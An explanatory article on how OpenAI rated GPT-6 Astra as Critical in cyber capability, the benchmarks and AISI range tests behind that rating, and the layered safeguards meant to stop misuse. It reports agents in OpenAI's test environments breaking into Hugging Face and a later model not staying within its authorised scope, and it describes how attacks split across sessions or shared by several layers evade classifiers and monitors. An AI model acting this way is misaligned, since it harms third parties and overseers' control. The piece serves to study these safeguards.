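# Testing AI Safeguards and Security Controls Before Releasing Models With Dangerous Cyber Capabilities

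## What safeguard testing is and why it grew in 2026

Safeguard testing means attacking the protections around an artificial intelligence model to find out whether they hold. Developers do this both before and after they release a model, and they also bring in outside companies and government institutes to do it. The models are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which now write and run code as readily as they write text. Some can now find unknown flaws in software and use them to break in. A developer that wants to sell such a model has to show that customers cannot easily use it to attack other people, and that the model will not do damage unprompted.

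The best documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability defined in advance. OpenAI promises stronger protections once a model reaches them. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and about seven months later it had one at Critical.

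That speed explains much of the growth in testing. A hole in a model's safeguards gets an attacker a working break-in program only if the model can write one. Holes in safeguards therefore matter as much as the model's ability once it can write such programs.

### The basic terms

A software flaw in a public library's self-service returns machine might let anyone who scans the same book twice in a row open the staff menu. While the manufacturer is unaware of it, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the people who could fix it have had zero days to do so. An exploit is a procedure, usually a piece of code, that uses a flaw to gain access or control that the owner never granted. In this example, the exploit could be a slip of paper with "scan twice, then press Settings" written on it. When the manufacturer releases a repair, the exploit stops working on every machine that installs it.

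The chat assistant has instructions never to give away the ending of a novel. A wording that gets it to do so anyway is a jailbreak. If the same wording works for every novel, it is a universal jailbreak, which is much worse for the library because one visitor can share it with all the others.

In red-teaming, skilled testers try to trick a model and its safeguards, then report what they find. If they also measure how well the safeguards work against someone who is seriously trying to get past them, they are doing robustness testing. For a model like Astra, the prohibited outputs are working exploits, and many of the testers are programs.

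### Three separate questions

Three questions are easy to confuse but must be answered separately: what a model can do, whether its safeguards stop people from using that ability, and whether the model and its test environments are secure.

In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, against a simulated company network with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model broke in on all 12 runs, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Switching the safeguards off made sense because a failed run with them on could mean either that the model couldn't break in or that it refused to try. But the result is weak evidence of what a paying customer could get from the model. AISI cautioned that a real attacker would also have to get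 past safeguards and monitoring, find a first way into the network, and evade or outrun its defenders. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, repeats that caution but doubts that those barriers would do much to stop an attack.

Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as trained refusals, classifiers (programs that scan conversations for dangerous content), account bans and restricted access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a set of tasks that require a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. Astra had the same ability in every test, but it completed 2.4% of the tasks under the default safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted security workers looser safeguards.

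The figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol were 5% and 90%, so the two models look nearly alike on this measure, although OpenAI rates them a whole threshold apart. The 2.4% also shows only how the safeguards handle ordinary requests, because OpenAI designed these tasks to check whether safeguards interfere with useful defensive work, and nobody was trying to trick the model. Robustness testing measures how well the safeguards hold up under attack.

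Security controls protect the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), the developer's own systems and the places where it runs tests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, bans and monitoring on the developer's servers, so even excellent safeguards lose most of their value if security controls fail. Test environments need these controls too. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task assigned by OpenAI rather than a customer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

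The danger that a model itself takes a harmful action nobody authorised does not fit neatly under either heading. It is one of two risk pathways that OpenAI designed Astra's protections around, and the other is a malicious person using the model. An unauthorised action can happen during a test, where isolation may contain it, or during a legitimate customer's project, where there is little or no isolation. For that case, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, which means training the model to act as its developer and users intend, and on monitors that can pause or end a conversation.

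### Astra from August to November 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached that view the night before. OpenAI had not found that Astra had this capability, but it acted on the possibility. In the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had "scaled up robustness testing of our safeguards and security controls". It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

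A tentative answer to the capability question had therefore prompted work on the other two. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The step went against the year's trend. In February, Anthropic, a rival developer, had rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it.

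Astra's Critical designation became firm on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had by then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections. It now judged them sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities going first to a small group of testers and later to Daybreak Blue.

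OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Customers in the Daybreak programme got access first, then a select group, with broad availability to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the launch version would help with defensive tasks such as security code review, but that exploit creation would remain blocked.

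GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the day OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI released it alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's efficient model for everyday work. Both models meet the Critical cyber threshold, according to system card passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In under eleven weeks, that level of capability had spread from a tightly restricted flagship to the model OpenAI recommends for daily use. OpenAI also disclosed that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, which is a good reason to test each one afresh.

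### Why cyber is hard to guard

The day before shipping a new version of a web server, a maintainer might give a model the source code and ask whether there is a way in and whether it works. A criminal might send the same request, and nothing in the text would distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes this dual-use problem in much the same terms, saying that a model that helps defenders find flaws in software could also help an attacker exploit them.

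Refusing everyone would be simple, but it would hinder defenders, who have to understand unfamiliar code, check whether a flaw is exploitable, and write and test the repair. OpenAI acknowledges that some of this work needs techniques with offensive uses. Security teams with more reports than they can handle check exploitability to decide what to fix first. The gains from helping defenders can be large. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released on 5 November for authorised vulnerability research, found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has since fixed many of them. Until Mozilla learned of these flaws, they were zero-days, and an attacker with the same list could have exploited them.

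Because the requests look alike, developers now sort the people who make them. Under this approach, called trusted access, vetted users get looser safeguards for legitimate work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue serves defenders, and a further tier, Daybreak Red, covers offensive-style work such as penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission). OpenAI at first released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved Daybreak Red customers, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks. Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, and a week later Anthropic rebuilt its verification programme around three tiers of access.

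For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter boundary that rules out most dual-use help. Even approved users do not get help with everything. Under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

Vetting reduces the risk of misuse but shifts some of it to approved users and their accounts. A criminal who steals a vetted user's account gets the same looser safeguards, and an approved researcher can do work outside the approved scope. OpenAI lists both among the risks it plans for.

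An attacker can also split an attack into several requests. For example, someone might ask on Monday how a program handles uploaded files, on Wednesday why it crashes on a certain file, and a week later, from another account, for a test that reproduces the crash. A programming teacher would readily answer all three, and a filter that reads one message at a time cannot catch the attack. OpenAI warns that individually allowed steps can add up to an attack when spread over several sessions, accounts or tools, so it assesses risk at the level of the whole operation or campaign.

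Biology is the other field in which OpenAI guards closely against misuse, but there the company worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence. Its hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, with a chance to block each one. That reasoning seems weaker in cyber, because a Critical model is by definition one that can get through many of the steps without a person guiding it, and it produces code that is ready to run.

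Tighter safeguards also block some legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI told users to expect more friction at Astra's launch than it ultimately wants, including interruptions to long-running tasks and to work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only blocked attacks, so testers also have to count blocked defenders.

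### What the safeguards are supposed to prevent

A threat model is a developer's account of who might attack, how, and to what end. For malicious use of Astra, OpenAI built its cyber threat model around three catastrophic scenarios:

- A wormable exploit against a widely used system. "Wormable" means that the attack can copy itself from one machine to the next without anyone having to click on anything.
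- Disruption of critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines.
- A major intrusion into international financial systems, with consequences in the billions of dollars.

For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs to discover flaws, build reliable exploits, chain the steps together and keep an intrusion going. Astra could fail this test by saving a competent team several months, even if it couldn't black out a city unaided. OpenAI considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. Presumably, Astra would save time for the well-resourced attackers and provide skills that the smaller operations lack.

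The threat model also covers harm that occurs without a malicious user. OpenAI's examples are a model that gains substantial unauthorised access, evades safety or security controls, or acts against someone's live system without explicit permission from a trusted user.

These scenarios determine testing priorities. OpenAI puts broadly reusable jailbreaks first, since many attackers could use one of them across many requests. Narrower failures are still a priority if they would enable an important step towards severe harm. A jailbreak that gets Astra to write a clumsy phishing email is much less serious, and a raw count of jailbreaks would hide that difference.

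Outsiders have a harder time checking how OpenAI weighed each scenario. Its leadership approved the release based on an internal Safeguards Report, and the system card includes only a public summary, which omits details that might help attackers. Withholding those details is sensible, but it means the public has to take the company's word for how much the safeguards reduce each risk. Testers also can't attempt a multibillion-dollar bank intrusion on real banks. They have to measure smaller things, such as whether a model refuses a request or completes one stage of a simulated attack, and infer the risk of a catastrophe from those results.

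## How a model's cyber capability level is set and what it requires

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI lists in the Astra system card. The first is that, with nobody helping it, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. The second is that, starting from no more than a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from beginning to end. A hardened system is one whose owner has already removed the easy ways to break in, for instance by turning off unneeded services and adding more layers of defense behind the first.

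The zero-day condition covers developing exploits. A model could meet it by exploiting browsers and operating systems in a laboratory, even if it couldn't navigate a real company's network. The whole-attack condition covers running an entire operation, from an instruction such as "get the research files" to obtaining the files.

### High and Critical

The current scheme dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could open "unprecedented new pathways". A tool that let an extortion gang attack fifty companies a week instead of five would amplify an existing pathway. If it let the gang's least skilled member break into systems that only a few intelligence services can enter today, it would open a new one.

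OpenAI's first framework also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentator's critique of the revision, accepts that nearly every new model would be at least Medium, but argues that the lower levels helped people think about how dangerous a model was. The commentator had also read the old Critical level as an instruction to stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. The current rules allow OpenAI to keep training a Critical model if its protections are good enough.

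So a Critical rating determines how strong the protections must be and how early they must be in place, but not whether OpenAI builds or sells the model. Because the protections depend on the rating, it is important to know how OpenAI arrives at it.

### What the benchmarks measured

Before it could rate Astra, OpenAI had to retire the two tests it had used for the High level, an internal set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench. Models had saturated both, scoring so close to the top that the results could no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI replaced them with four public benchmarks and two internal ones.

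ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, the official fix and ordinary debugging tools, and must use the flaw to gain increasing control over the engine. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A flaw earns full credit if the model reaches that final stage in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

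OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated. The flaws are old and public, so Astra's training data may have included them or discussions of how to exploit them (a problem known as contamination). In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024 and used that to take control of the engine. Either flaw would serve a real attacker, but the episode weakens the perfect score as evidence that Astra can work out an exploit for a flaw that is new to it. V8 is also only one component of a browser, and ExploitBench tests it without the full set of defences that surround it in Chrome.

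To avoid the contamination, OpenAI built a second version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing far less text. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits. Finding these two is better evidence of its capability than the perfect score, because a model is unlikely to have memorised a flaw that was not yet public. OpenAI ran Astra with Daybreak Blue access for these published results, so they exceed what an ordinary customer could obtain.

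ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. Of its 869 challenges, 502 involve flaws in ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use the flaw to run code on a remote machine and retrieve a secret string, with no credit for partial progress. A second program then judges whether the model used the intended flaw or found a shortcut.

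Astra looks less capable on this test. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, which draws on OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6 Cyber, gives Astra 42.43%, and 29.69% on a hardened version of the same benchmark. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.45% and 36.94%. The older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, scored 32.1% on the ordinary version, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Astra therefore failed on more than half of the flaws in the ordinary version, even though it was given each one. Astra, a Critical model, scored only about ten percentage points higher than the High model, and these scores don't show where the threshold between the two levels should be.

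OpenAI also tested skills that come before exploitation:

- **SEC-Bench Pro** asks the model to find flaws in large JavaScript engines, using 183 confirmed cases from V8 and from SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox. Atom Heart Magazine puts Astra at 85.38%. OpenAI had found the public grader unreliable at tracing a crash to its cause, so it added another AI agent to check each result.
- **SRE-Bench** asks the model to work out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Given four tries at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. The 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs, which makes contamination less of a worry.
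- **Sandbox Bench**, an internal test, contains 22 challenges modelled on software that OpenAI uses in its own systems, including the kind that filters a model's outgoing network traffic. Astra broke 10 and Sol broke 1. All but one of the flaws in the set were zero-days.

The software attacked in Sandbox Bench resembles some of the software that helps contain OpenAI's own models. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this layer, because virtual machines and other barriers stand behind it. Still, a model getting through nearly half of the first layer is a good reason to require protections before release.

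### Trials on real software

None of these benchmarks tests the zero-day condition directly. Most start from a known flaw, and most run against one component at a time. OpenAI therefore set up longer trials in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software.

The company's security experts supervised the trials but could only watch for danger and check the results. They were told not to share their knowledge, suggest where to look or steer Astra away from dead ends, although human researchers normally do all of this when they work with an AI agent. Astra got a goal, the source code and working copies of the target, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

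Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in the browser and chain them into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the sealed area where a browser runs code from web pages. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. Opening a single HTML file, the format of an ordinary web page, was enough for the finished attack to run commands on the host computer.

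Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in the operating system's latest source code and used them to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. An attacker would first need some access to the machine, so this is one stage of a break-in, but it's the stage that operating-system makers work hard to prevent.

These trials are the best public support for the Critical rating, but they are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI withholds the products' names and the exploit details because many machines may still be unpatched. It says its experts supervised several trials, but it describes only two and doesn't say how many failed. Two severe successes against real, hardened products are alarming however many trials failed, but readers can't tell how reliably Astra can achieve them.

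### Irregular's results and the word "many"

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody plants a flaw in it or prepares a route, although some challenges allow a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, and Sol 34, or 15%. Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

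| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally badly on everything below Elite. The labels are people's predictions of difficulty, and they evidently don't match what is difficult for the models. This is a reason for caution about setting a capability threshold at "hard" or hardened targets, because the threshold may not separate what a model can do from what it can't.

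Some of Astra's successes were serious. In a widely used open-source database, it found a flaw that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also ran its own code in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, and a complete attack would have needed a second exploit to escape it. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them. Irregular estimates that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token (a small unit of text that models read and write) for both.

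But Irregular, the outside tester, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, which fits poorly with OpenAI's rating. The zero-day condition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while OpenAI's published trials cover only one browser and one operating system.

Different set-ups may explain part of the gap. OpenAI gave Astra dozens of helpers and let it work for more than a day, while Irregular had hundreds of challenges to get through and doesn't say how long it allowed for each. They may also mean different things by "hardened". The ordinary public version of a browser is hardened by most people's standards, but a tester might reserve "fully hardened" for a system with every optional defence switched on. OpenAI doesn't specify which sense its condition uses, how many systems count as "many", or whether a browser on a laptop is a "critical system" in the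 way a power station's control computer is.

GPT-6 Cyber raised the same difficulty in November. OpenAI's researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, as Mehraj reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The number is large, but the flaws are all in one system, and people directed the work. On a later and larger set of FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 and Astra solved 96. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical even though, according to Atom Heart Magazine, it again beat no fully hardened target and none of the 15 hardest cases.

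The public evidence for Astra does not meet the zero-day condition if the condition is read strictly. OpenAI seems to read it more loosely, as covering a model that has broken a few very well-defended products by itself and could plausibly break more. The looser reading is better for safety, because a threshold is meant to trigger protections before the harm, and protections would be late if they began only after a model had demonstrably broken many critical systems. But another company with the same test results could have chosen the strict reading and rated Astra High.

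### A simulated company network

OpenAI had less evidence for the whole-attack condition when it made its decision. The closest evidence came from CyScenarioBench, another Irregular suite, in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage operation and recover when a step fails. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 scenarios, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

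Much stronger evidence arrived on 1 December, three months after the designation, when AISI published the test in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks and defence. An earlier one, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network, and an attack on it has 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no route that anyone had put there on purpose. (Mathur's article calls Zero Energy itself weakly defended, a description that belongs to The Last Ones.)

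The Zero Energy network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The network has separately administered parts for corporate business, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on the machines and a dedicated workstation for the administrator.

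The model started on a machine connected to this network, with no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. AISI gave it that objective and nothing else. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
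| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian he had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

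A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI had planned. The models could reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. In AISI's words, the model "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows that Astra, starting inside the network without a password, could take control of its most sensitive part, but not whether Astra could have got in from outside. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

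The network also had no security team, human or AI, watching for intruders and responding to them, although its machines had automated protection. That matters because the median attack lasts 15 hours or more, and a competent team might notice something in that time. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if defenders react in time.

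The test also differed from real conditions in smaller ways. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software had no patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. The models' cyber safeguards were also off.

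Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. AISI regards its results as a lower bound, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve on them.

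Even with the router error, Zero Energy matches the whole-attack condition better than anything OpenAI had published in September. The models received only a high-level goal, faced a hardened target, and found routes that neither the builders nor the reviewers knew about. The network had no defenders, so someone determined to resist the Critical label could still call it a soft target. I don't think many people who defend networks would rely much on that argument, because professionals took five months to build this one and it held out in none of the 23 completed Astra runs.

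### What each level obliges OpenAI to do

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* extends the same standard to development, whether or not the company plans to release the model, because theft and unauthorised action can do damage before the model is released.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was clearer about when protections had to be in place than about what they had to be. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, High cyber capability required security controls, safeguards against misuse once outsiders could use the model and, probably, protections against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI used the model widely inside the company. The commentary also observed that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses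 to Critical capability.

So OpenAI had to work out much of the answer when it already had a model that might be Critical. By 1 September it had a standard for misuse that closely follows the threshold. Safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. If the model acts without permission, safeguards must quickly detect and contain the action. In November OpenAI set out its measures separately for research, internal use and external release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

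OpenAI makes this decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, and then the company's leadership decides. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk leaves them a lot of room for judgment, since two careful people could disagree about whether the same jailbreak results show that the remaining risk is small enough.

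### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI tends to act before it is certain that a model has reached a capability threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out stronger safeguards and wider testing. It cited that precedent when it warned about Astra in August 2026.

The delays that followed had two causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, to the break-in. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls, but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after that date. The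 framework should not be credited with all of these delays, because OpenAI would have had reason to stop anyway after its agents broke into another company.

The limits on who could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities follow more directly from the rating. But a Critical rating doesn't require one particular form of access. The tightly restricted GPT-6 Cyber and the everyday GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical, and OpenAI's safeguards let users reach more of the ability in one than in the other. The limits therefore depend heavily on those safeguards working.

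In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months, after further incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider reports. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A capability benchmark would not have caught this behavioural failure, which can make a model less fit for release than its predecessor even if it is no better at hacking.

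### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, ran the most important trials on products it doesn't name, and decided what the results meant. It also adjusted the scoring of ExploitBench, which slightly raised the scores, and changed the grading of SEC-Bench Pro. Its leadership then judged whether its safeguards were good enough to sell the product. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, during this process. A company can loosen its rules when they become inconvenient, and Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause six months earlier.

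OpenAI's rating leaned toward caution, whereas the obvious fear is that a developer will understate what its model can do. The company acted in August on a possibility, and in September it chose the higher level on evidence that a strict reader could have called insufficient. Calling a model "too dangerous for ordinary customers" can also flatter the product, but the label brought delays and stricter controls, so it would be a burdensome way to advertise.

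Outsiders can check a fair amount of the capability evidence, too. Irregular and AISI each found a large jump from Sol to Astra, using tests that OpenAI did not design. Testing an exploit gives a clear result, and software makers can test the flaws that OpenAI reports to them. Mozilla, for example, judged for itself that the 81 Firefox flaws were of high severity. None of these parties decided whether Astra was Critical, and AISI's Zero Energy result came too late to affect the launch. Still, a developer that claimed a much lower level than its model deserved would run a real risk of being publicly contradicted, at least after outsiders gained access to the model.

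The reply is much weaker on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, which is the other half of the decision. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards switched off, and working exploits, however many there are, can't show that a criminal would fail to obtain one. Releasing Astra could therefore be a mistake even if OpenAI is right that it is Critical.

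## The layers of protection under test

OpenAI does not expect any one safeguard to stop everyone who wants to misuse Astra. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published two months before OpenAI had a model at the High level, argued that cybersecurity touches almost every field, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone. The company decided to layer several kinds of safeguard.

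Suppose a contractor who maintains a clinic's computers finds a flaw in its appointment software. He asks Astra for a working exploit, hoping to scare the owner into paying for an upgrade. A thief who wants the patient records could send the same message.

### From request to answer

The first layer is Astra's own training. The model reads the conversation and either helps, helps with part of the task, or refuses. OpenAI trained it on disallowed requests and jailbreaks. Because an agent can do harm by running a command without writing anything objectionable, OpenAI also built practice environments from records of real cyber sessions to teach Astra to act safely as well as answer safely. Astra can't check whether the contractor works for the clinic and would probably refuse his request, while a thief might get help by wording a request in a way the training did not anticipate.

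If Astra starts to answer, an activation classifier may interrupt it. The classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, checking for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. When it detects one, OpenAI's system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and the answer then resumes or ends. OpenAI applies this arrangement only to higher-risk uses, and has to train a new classifier for every model because the patterns differ. A harmful answer can get through if it produces an unfamiliar pattern or if the separate check wrongly clears it.

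Every conversation also passes through a two-tier monitor. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that check only whether a message concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If any of them flags the message, it goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to match answers to a list of threats and block any in a high-risk category. An attack that doesn't look like cybersecurity can get past the classifiers and never reach the reasoner. The reasoner can also miss a harmful answer by putting it in the wrong category.

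The reasoner also enforces some rules that are stricter than the trained refusals. For example, it blocks users outside trusted access from getting help with chaining exploits or searching for flaws on a large scale. In offline tests, it performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. But Astra is far better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so at the same error rate, the answers it wrongly lets through are more dangerous. For Astra, OpenAI put more of its new work into the refusals and into making the safeguards take account of earlier conversations.

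These layers are also less separate than a list of them suggests. Where OpenAI uses the activation classifier to pause answers, it sends worrying conversations to the same safety reasoner. Some topical classifiers, like the activation classifier, rely on the model's internal activity. One blind spot could therefore affect several of the detection layers.

Account-level enforcement works over a longer period. Automated systems search an account's history of warning signs, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, for patterns that "would not be clear from any single moment", as OpenAI put it when it introduced GPT-5.6. OpenAI can respond with extra monitoring, tighter blocking, a suggestion to apply for trusted access, a suspension or a ban. A business that serves many people through one account can label each person's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one of them without cutting off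 the rest. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. It also comes late by design, because a pattern takes time to form, and someone who spreads the work over several accounts may never produce one.

Trusted access is the only layer that relaxes the others. An organisation applies for its team, or an individual proves who they are, and OpenAI decides whether to relax the safeguards for them. Monitoring continues either way. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security, or they get only standard access. This makes vetted accounts harder to steal, but it doesn't stop misuse by someone who passed vetting with bad intentions.

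### The stricter refusal boundary

In training, Astra learned a second, stricter policy that rules out most dual-use help for risky accounts. OpenAI also gives its monitors more of those users' past conversations. Under a similar setting for biology, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers.

This is a sensible way to use an uncertain suspicion. If OpenAI is only 30% sure that someone is a criminal, a ban is too harsh, but that may be enough reason to stop helping them test exploits. However, the setting will be wrong whenever the suspicion is wrong. A thief on his first day with a clean account gets the ordinary boundary, while the contractor might get the strict one after a week of asking about the same flaw from different angles. The contractor's best remedy would be to apply for trusted access.

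### When three layers work like one

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three. The 10% figure is plausible, since Astra's refusals alone failed on 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak set.

If the same attacks defeat all three layers, the combined miss rate is 10%, and the second and third layers have added nothing. A small overlap already does a lot of damage. Suppose that 1% of attacks use a trick that works on every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each one still misses 10% overall, but together they now miss about 1.07%, more than ten times the independent figure. (In principle the overlap can also help. If no attack beats more than one layer, the three together miss nothing.)

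The correct calculation multiplies three different quantities:

- the share of attacks that get past the refusal;
- the share of *those* that get past the classifier;
- the share of what remains that gets past the reasoner.

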